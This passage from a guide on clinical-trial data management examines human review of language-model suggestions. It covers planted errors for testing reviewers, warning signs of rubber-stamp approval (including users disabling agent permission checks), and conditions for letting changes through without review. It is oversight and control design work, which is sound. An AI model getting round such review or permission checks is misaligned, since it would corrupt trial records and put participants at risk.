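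A planted error must never reach the record. At level 3, the process that writes accepted changes can hold a list of planted suggestions and reject them. That doesn't work at level 2, because the coordinator types the value directly into the form. The software should therefore require a decision first and reveal any planted error before the form opens. The list of planted errors should be stored where neither the reviewers nor the model can read it.

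Reviewers should know that the team plants errors, but not when. Telling them right after each decision whether they missed a planted error also gives them practice that ordinary work rarely provides, because most wrong acceptances are never discovered. The team should use the results mainly to improve the review screen and the workload. Reviewers who expect punishment for a miss may start rejecting good suggestions to be safe.

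### Second reviewers and daily limits

Having two people review every suggestion would be expensive, so it makes sense to reserve the second reviewer for values that could change the main result or a participant's treatment. In the blood pressure trial, these could include any suggestion that moves a potassium result across 5.5, which the analysis counts as high, or 6.0, where doctors stop the drug. A change from 4.4 to 4.5 needs only one reviewer.

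The second reviewer should not see the first one's decision. The data cleaners' decisions moved towards the expert's flags, and a note such as "already approved by the data manager" could have a similar effect. It also helps if the two reviewers check different things. The coordinator can check the laboratory report, while a doctor who hasn't seen the suggestion checks whether the result fits the participant's other tests and symptoms.

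Limiting the number of decisions per day addresses fatigue. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises older research, mostly on aviation, medicine and the military, in which people were especially likely to skip their own checks when they had a lot else to think about. No study cited here establishes the right limit. A team could start with 40 suggestions per person per day, split into two sessions, and lower the number if people miss more planted errors towards the end of a session. At three minutes per suggestion, that is two hours of work a day, and one person would need 25 working days to review 1,000 suggestions.

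If the queue grows faster than that, the team should reduce the number of suggestions instead of hurrying the reviewers. A program can handle fixed conversions under approved rules, and the model can stop flagging differences that don't matter. Potentially dangerous results should go to the front of the queue and never wait because someone has reached a daily limit.

### Signs that review is failing

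The acceptance rate is the easiest number to collect, but it is hard to interpret. With 50 wrong suggestions among 1,000, perfect reviewers would accept 95%. Reviewers who catch 70% of the errors would accept 96.5%, and people who never read anything would accept 100%. A rate near 100% is therefore a good reason to investigate, but 96% could mean either careful or mediocre review. The following signs are more informative together:

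- **Decisions take seconds.** Nobody can open a laboratory report, find the right line and compare it in three seconds. The software should measure how long the report was on the screen, not how long the suggestion waited. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median wait rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while the reviewers wrote fewer comments.
- **Reviewers miss planted errors,** particularly late in a session.
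- **One person approves a long run of suggestions without an edit or a rejection.** Yu and colleagues recommend that someone else inspect such runs, and that teams rotate reviewers.
- **The reasons are all the same.** Forty entries reading "matches report" may all be true, but they are also what someone would write without opening a report.
- **Two reviewers never disagree.** The second person may be able to see the first one's decision, or may assume that the first one checked.
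- **People ask for an "accept all" button or find a way around the review.** By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about commands.
- **Later checks find errors in accepted values.** If a monitor comparing the database with laboratory reports finds more errors in accepted suggestions than in other entries, the review is making the data worse.

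*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, so too much trust in the model is not always the cause. More training would do little to help a coordinator who has 200 suggestions to clear before the monitor visits.

When several of these signs appear, the team should turn off the "accept" button for the affected records and go back to having people type changes from the source. Someone who wasn't involved in the original decisions should then recheck the suggestions accepted since reviewers last did well on planted errors, starting with potassium results near 5.5 and 6.0. The team can list all of these from the stored suggestions.

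## What the restriction costs in usefulness, and when to relax it

Careful review takes time, so a model that leaves every decision to people may not save them much. The data capture systems REDCap and Castor have both added generative AI while keeping a person between the model and the study data, but they use it for very different tasks.

### REDCap's three AI features

REDCap added a writing helper, summaries of free text and automatic translation in January 2025. *REDCap adds generative AI tools, with human oversight built in* (VUMC News, Vanderbilt University Medical Center, September 2026) describes a paper about these tools by Shyr, Harris and colleagues in *JAMIA Open*. The developers chose to start with low-risk tasks in which a person reviews the model's suggestion and the underlying research data never change.

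The features are off until an administrator at the institution turns them on and connects REDCap to an AI service. At launch, the only choice was OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. REDCap reaches them through a private connection, and the institution pays for them. Turning the features on for the whole institution turns them on in every project by default, so a study team may find them already active. These details come from the release notes in *REDCap 15.0 LTS New Features*, posted by Washington University in St. Louis.

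The user guide *REDCap AI Tools* (2026) describes the AI server as isolated from the public internet and designed not to keep data. It advises users to confirm that their institution's server works this way before they send it sensitive data. Wake Forest CTSI's *New AI Features Available In Enterprise REDCap System* (2025) promises that no data will go to third parties. The launch version relied on a rented Microsoft service, so a team should ask exactly what that promise covers.

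Suppose a coordinator in the blood pressure trial wants simpler wording for the question about dizziness. The coordinator clicks a purple wand in the text editor and picks a reading level, and a window opens with the current text at the top and the model's suggestion below. According to *AI Writing Tools* (2026), the "Use it" button copies the suggestion into the upper box, where the coordinator can still edit it. "Finalize Text & Close" moves the text into REDCap's editor, but REDCap stores nothing until the coordinator saves the page. This is level 2, because a person copies the text across and saves it under their own login. However, the coordinator can accept and save the suggestion in three clicks without reading it.

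Summaries are at level 1. The user opens a report and clicks the wand above a column of free text to get a summary, limited by default to 150 words. The model receives only the records in the report, so filtering the report by hospital gives a summary for that hospital. Fields with any validation rule have no wand, so the user can't summarize a potassium field that accepts only numbers. According to *AI Summarization* (2026), REDCap discards the summary when the user closes the window, unless the user has copied or downloaded it. A team that acts on a summary should therefore keep a copy.

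The translation tool is closer to level 3. One click fills in every untranslated phrase on a form, and a red dot next to each phrase turns green. The user can edit the results before clicking "Save Changes" once to store them all. The tool skips phrases that already have a translation, so it doesn't overwrite anyone's corrections. But a dot turns green once a translation exists, even if nobody has read it, and the common parts of REDCap's interface alone contain more than 500 phrases. The language name that the user types also goes into the prompt, so a misspelling can produce the wrong language.

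That is less strict than level 2, which was suggested earlier for translations before their first use. *AI Translations* (2026) recommends that a fluent speaker review the output. If that person checks every phrase before anyone clicks "Save Changes", the difference is small.

The claim that study data never change also has an exception. The first release kept the writing tool out of formatted text fields on data entry forms, but version 15.0.3 added it to some of them two weeks later. Staff can now have the model shorten a description of a side effect and save the result as study data. "Felt faint twice on standing, nearly fell" might become "dizziness", which omits the near fall. The model still has no write access, but at level 2 its words can end up in the record. A team that doesn't want this can avoid the formatting option for those fields or ask the administrator to disable the writing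 tool for the project.

### Who uses them

According to VUMC News, 18 institutions had turned on REDCap's AI features seven months after the release, most of them outside the United States. That is about 0.2% of the more than 8,400 institutions that use REDCap. Eight reported sustained use across 1,171 projects. Vanderbilt, where the developers work, had 958 projects that used at least one feature. If it is one of the eight, the other seven averaged about 30 projects each.

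These numbers are weak evidence of whether the features are useful, because an institution needed a cloud account, a budget and probably a privacy review before anyone could use them. The paper predicts that wider adoption will depend on institutions setting up their own approved AI services. Other institutions have since joined, including Indiana University, which planned to offer all three features from January 2026. Summaries were the most popular feature, so people do seem to find some output useful even though it never enters the record.

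Still, the three features do little of what research groups want a model for. None of them flags doubtful potassium values, drafts queries or suggests codes for side effects. REDCap's developers plan a tool that extracts information from clinical notes. Its output would be study data, so how people accept it would matter much more.

### Entering extracted values

Castor already offers a tool of that kind, called Catalyst. It reads paper records, uploaded files and records retrieved on a patient's behalf, and turns them into values for the trial's forms. Before it processes a file, a program on the local system removes identifying details. A person, given a link to the source document, accepts or overrides each value before it enters the database. Catalyst submits the value in the coordinator's name and flags it as coming from the tool. This is level 3, and the entry is close to what the European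 guidelines seem to call for.

Castor (2026) describes a live test by Brad Hightower, who runs research sites around Oklahoma City and advises the company, using files he had altered to look for weaknesses. Catalyst rejected a file whose patient ID didn't match the selected record, and it correctly turned "patient does not possess a history of renal failure" into "renal failure: none". Hightower concluded that Catalyst passed. One session run by the seller with made-up files isn't enough to establish an error rate. But the automatic patient ID check is an advantage over a coordinator working alone, who might copy a result from another participant's report.

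Catalyst mostly fills empty fields, so it usually has no earlier value to overwrite. A wrong new value can still do as much harm as a wrong correction. A European team would also need to check how the screen presents each value, because the EMA guideline discourages prefilled fields.

*Precision Data Management*, a preprint about combining REDCap with language models, describes a more ambitious system with model-driven data cleaning, real-time locking and automated coding in MedDRA, the standard dictionary of medical terms for side effects. The abstract claims better data quality and less manual work but gives no figures. Anyone considering such a system should first ask whether a coder approves each code (level 3) or nobody does (level 4), because "automated" could mean either.

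### An experiment with research coordinators

*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (Babaeipour, Charest and Wright, 2026) tested how much time people save when they still have to check a model's work. Thirteen research coordinators read trial protocols, the documents that set out how a trial will run, and entered the details in a spreadsheet. Each coordinator worked on two protocols, one with an empty spreadsheet and one with a spreadsheet that a model had already filled in, which the coordinator had to check, complete and correct. The researchers randomised the order, the protocols and the kinds of information. The coordinators completed 97 tasks, 50 of them with the model's draft.

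The median time per protocol fell from 150 minutes to 90, and the mean from 168 to 121. Accuracy, scored out of 100, depended heavily on the kind of information:

| Information | By hand | Checking the model's draft | Model alone, across all the protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects: definitions and reporting | 46 | 76 | 78 |
| General details | 74 | 80 | 76 |
| Who may join the trial | 97 | 94 | 78 |
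| Treatments | 56 | 67 | 69 |
| Site requirements | 49 | 50 | 46 |
| Visit schedule | 66 | 69 | 71 |

Averaged over all tasks, scores were about 73 with the draft and 63 without it. About half of that gap comes from side-effect information, which is scattered through a protocol and which coordinators working by hand often left blank. Coordinators did slightly better without the model on the criteria for joining a trial, but that comparison rests on only 12 tasks.

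The last column of the table shows that the coordinators clearly improved the model's draft only for the joining criteria. In three categories, the checked drafts scored slightly lower than the model's own average. Those small differences mean little because the protocols weren't identical, but the coordinators don't appear to have corrected much. They may have saved some of the time by not checking closely.

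There are other reasons for caution. The coordinators reported their own times, a model did the scoring, and models helped prepare the reference answers, which could favour drafts written by a model. All three authors work for the company that makes the system. But the drafts came mainly from GPT-4o mini, already an old model. A later version of the system, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, scored 88% on its own, and today's models are newer still.

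Time savings are smaller in other kinds of work. The law students who reviewed debt cases for Worledge and colleagues needed about a quarter less time per requirement. *Exploring Feature Priorities and User Needs in Developing Virtual Study Assistants* summarises an earlier study of health translation, in which correcting a machine's draft was 14% faster than starting from scratch. Only 11% to 16% of those drafts needed no editing.

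### Working out the saving

A team can estimate its own saving with a simple formula:

time saved per field = time by hand − time to review − (share redone × time by hand)

Suppose staff need 60 seconds to find a value in a source document and type it in. A thousand fields then take 16.7 hours. If a model proposes the values, staff review each one in 20 seconds, and they redo 10% by hand, the review takes 5.6 hours and the repeated work 1.7 hours. The team saves 9.4 hours. Slower review quickly reduces that:

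| Review time per field | Time saved per 1,000 fields |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 9.4 hours |
| 36 seconds | 5.0 hours |
| 54 seconds | None |
| 60 seconds | 1.7 hours lost |

Faster review would save more time here than a better model. Reducing the share redone from 10% to 1% would save another 1.5 hours, while reducing the review time from 20 seconds to 10 would save 2.8 hours. Most of the 60 seconds is probably spent finding the right line in the right laboratory report, and a reviewer who also has to find it will take nearly as long. The review screen described earlier removes most of that work by opening the report at the right place, which doesn't require a language model.

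The formula also gives a larger saving when review is careless. At five seconds per field, the apparent saving rises to 13.6 hours, but nobody is checking properly at that speed. Whenever a team reports time saved, it should therefore also report how many planted errors the reviewers caught.

Searching for errors needs a different calculation, because each suggestion creates new work. At three minutes each, checking 1,000 suggestions takes 50 hours. If 900 of them lead to a real error, the team spends just over three minutes per error found, which is well worth the time. If only 100 do, it spends half an hour per error, and the site staff will soon get annoyed.

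### Work that has to wait or doesn't get done

Read-only assistance makes some work impossible, such as correcting data overnight. The model can find a misplaced decimal point at two in the morning, but the value stays wrong until the coordinator has checked the report, which may take days. This delay matters less for safety than it might seem, because the software can immediately alert the trial's doctors to a potassium of 8.4 without changing the value. The loss is mainly in routine work, where a team might have hoped to find the data clean in the morning.

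The restriction also slows down long series of edits in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose a hospital has accidentally created two records for the same participant. Someone has to merge the records, renumber the visits, move the laboratory results, attach each side effect to the right visit and close the duplicate queries. An agent with write access might finish in minutes, but if every step waits a day for approval, the job takes a week.

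The model can instead make all the changes on a scratch copy and submit the differences together. This leaves only one decision to wait for, but a harder one. If the two records belong to sisters treated at the same hospital, all the later steps are wrong too. Models have also been least reliable at this sort of job, since even the best ones in DELEGATE-52 lost about a quarter of a document's content over 20 edits.

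Some corrections are too minor to review one by one. Removing a stray space from a comment might help someone searching the data later, but it may not justify 20 seconds of review. Reviewing 5,000 such comments would take about 28 hours, so the spaces will probably stay. A short script that people approve once would work better than 5,000 suggestions.

### What happened when software skipped the review

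Skipping reviews that seem unnecessary is the obvious way to recover some of the lost time. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who designed guarded commits, tested this on 271,035 past decisions. Their software went through the decisions in order and identified reviews it could have skipped, either by reusing an earlier decision on a matching case or by applying a rule for low-risk cases. They then compared the results with the person's actual decisions.

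| Type of work | Past decisions | Skipped by reuse alone | Skipped by reuse and rules | Skipped cases where the person had decided differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes by AI agents | 33,056 | 0.9% | 8.5% | About 1% |
| Wikipedia translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 25.0% | About 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 72.0% (no rule) | About 38% |

The rule for code let through changes that affected only documentation, and it worked well. The rule for translations covered short passages on low-risk subjects that passed automatic checks of terminology and structure. People had edited about 63% of the passages that this rule would have published unchanged, even though it sounds as sensible as the rule for code.

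The checks had missed what the editors cared about. Across reuse and the rule, editors had decided differently on 25,004 of the skipped translations, and Bindschaedler and colleagues searched these for patterns. The editor had smoothed clumsy wording in 1,768 cases and moved phrases around in 1,531. Another 145 involved a specialised term. The researchers couldn't explain the remaining 86%.

A different decision isn't always a better one. Two good translators rarely produce the same sentence, and even reuse alone, which required identical source text, differed from the person's decision about a third of the time. The 1% for code shows that reviewers usually approved documentation changes, but they may not have read them closely.

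For the writing suggestions, the software matched cases by the preceding text and the prompt but not by the suggested words, which probably explains why an earlier decision was often a poor guide.

A rule for potassium could fail in the same way. Suppose the team automatically accepts any correction if the new value is between 2.5 and 6.5 and close to the participant's earlier results. The rule would accept a change from a true 8.4 to 4.8, because it checks only whether the new value is plausible, and the model chose 4.8 for its plausibility.

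Under the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a rule may replace review only if the policy states in advance which cases the rule covers, what its checks test, which failures they would miss and how to reverse a mistake. They don't accept past agreement with reviewers as sufficient grounds. That seems right, especially where reviewers approve nearly everything.

### Conditions for letting a change through

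A team can stop reviewing each change without giving the model write access. The process that writes accepted changes can keep the only credential and apply a rule that a named person has approved. Changes under that rule are effectively at level 4, since nobody reviews them first, but the model still can't change anything the rule doesn't cover.

The case for doing this gets stronger as models improve. Suppose again that reviewers spend 20 seconds on each of 1,000 suggestions, catch 70% of the wrong ones and spend a minute redoing each one they catch:

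| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Errors caught | Staff time | Time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 6.7 hours | 6 minutes |
| 1% | 7 | 5.7 hours | 49 minutes |
| 0.1% | 0.7 on average | 5.6 hours | 8 hours |

Eight hours is reasonable for catching a potassium error that could harm a participant, but far too long for correcting the code of one mild headache. A low error rate alone therefore does not justify dropping review, and the team should require four conditions before doing so.

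The restriction should be relaxed only for changes the team can reverse before anyone acts on them. Codes for mild side effects qualify if someone checks them before the next safety report. Contact with participants doesn't, because nobody can undo a phone call. When Hightower tried an AI voice system for recruiting patients, it told someone in Oklahoma that the study was in Michigan.

A program must also be able to check that the change is correct, not just plausible. This excludes most corrections, because the evidence is usually in a document that a person has to read. The changes that best meet this condition, such as converting glucose from one stated unit to another, often don't need a language model. A model can help write the conversion script, and a person can review it once. Side-effect codes meet the condition only partly. A program can confirm that a code exists in the dictionary,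 but it can't always confirm that "felt woozy" means dizziness rather than drowsiness.

Where the program can't check everything, the team needs to measure the model's error rate on its own data. A coder could assign codes to 300 side effects without seeing the model's answers, and a second person could settle any differences between the two. If the model made no mistakes in 300, its true error rate is probably below 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.29%, the pooled error rate for data typed by one person, the model would need about 1,030 correct answers in a row. These results apply only to the version of the model that the team tested.

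The last condition is a rule for stopping. A coder could recode a random 5% of the automatic changes, and the software could return to human review as soon as two of the latest 100 sampled codes are wrong. If the true error rate had risen to 5%, a sample of 100 would trigger the stop 96% of the time. At a rate of 0.3%, it would do so by chance about 4% of the time. The rule is slower to detect a smaller rise, and at 2% a sample of 100 would trigger the stop about 60% of the time. The software should also stop when the provider replaces the model or the team adopts a new version of the dictionary. The process that holds the credential should enforce the stop without waiting for a team decision.

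In the blood pressure trial, the conditions lead to different answers for different changes:

| Change without individual review | Can the team reverse it in time? | Can a program check it? | Sensible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a neutral query about a doubtful value | Mostly; a needless query wastes a few minutes | Partly; it can block queries that propose a value | Yes, with a daily limit |
| Converting units that the form states | Yes, if it happens before anyone uses the value | Yes | Yes, with an ordinary program |
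| Coding mild side effects | Yes, until the next safety report | Partly | Perhaps, after measuring the error rate |
| Translating a form | Not once participants have answered | No | No |
| Correcting a potassium result | Not if a doctor has acted on it | Only against an electronic laboratory file | No |

Queries are probably the best place to start relaxing the restriction. Automatic range checks already send them without a data manager's approval, and a query doesn't change the value. If the model could send its own queries overnight, the coordinator would have them in the morning, which would recover some of the time lost to waiting. The team should track the share of queries that turn out to be pointless and lower the daily limit if it rises.

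Wherever a site controls the data, the investigator would also have to authorise the class of changes in advance.

### Whether relaxing is worth the effort

The best argument for relaxing the restriction is that it protects people's attention. The decline among Anthropic's testers suggests that a coordinator who has just approved 60 trivial suggestions is less likely to notice a dangerous one. Removing the trivial ones from the queue saves time and could also make the remaining review safer.

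The time saved in a single trial may be small, though. Suppose the 400 participants report 2,000 mild side effects. Coding 300 of them independently takes 3.3 hours longer than reviewing the model's suggestions. Skipping the review of the other 1,700 saves 9.4 hours, but recoding a 5% sample of those takes 1.4 hours. The team saves less than five hours over the whole trial, before subtracting the time needed to write, validate and document the rule. If the model's error rate is just under 1%, as many as 17 wrong codes could also go uncorrected, minus any found in the sample. The sample would total only 85 codes by the end of the trial, so a rise in errors might go unnoticed for months.

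A central coding group that handles 20,000 such codes a year would save about 90 hours on the same assumptions. It would also reach its first 100 sampled codes after about five weeks, so the stopping rule would have time to work. Such a group could reasonably relax the review of mild side effects.

Even there, rules tend to expand. Once a rule works well for mild side effects, someone will suggest adding moderate ones, then the conditions that participants had before the trial. Each addition looks small, but the error rate measured for mild side effects doesn't cover it, and coders who rarely assign codes themselves may become worse at judging the sample. The group should therefore measure the error rate for each new class of changes before including it. A team running a single trial would probably gain more by spending the same effort on a screen that opens the right laboratory report at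 the right line.
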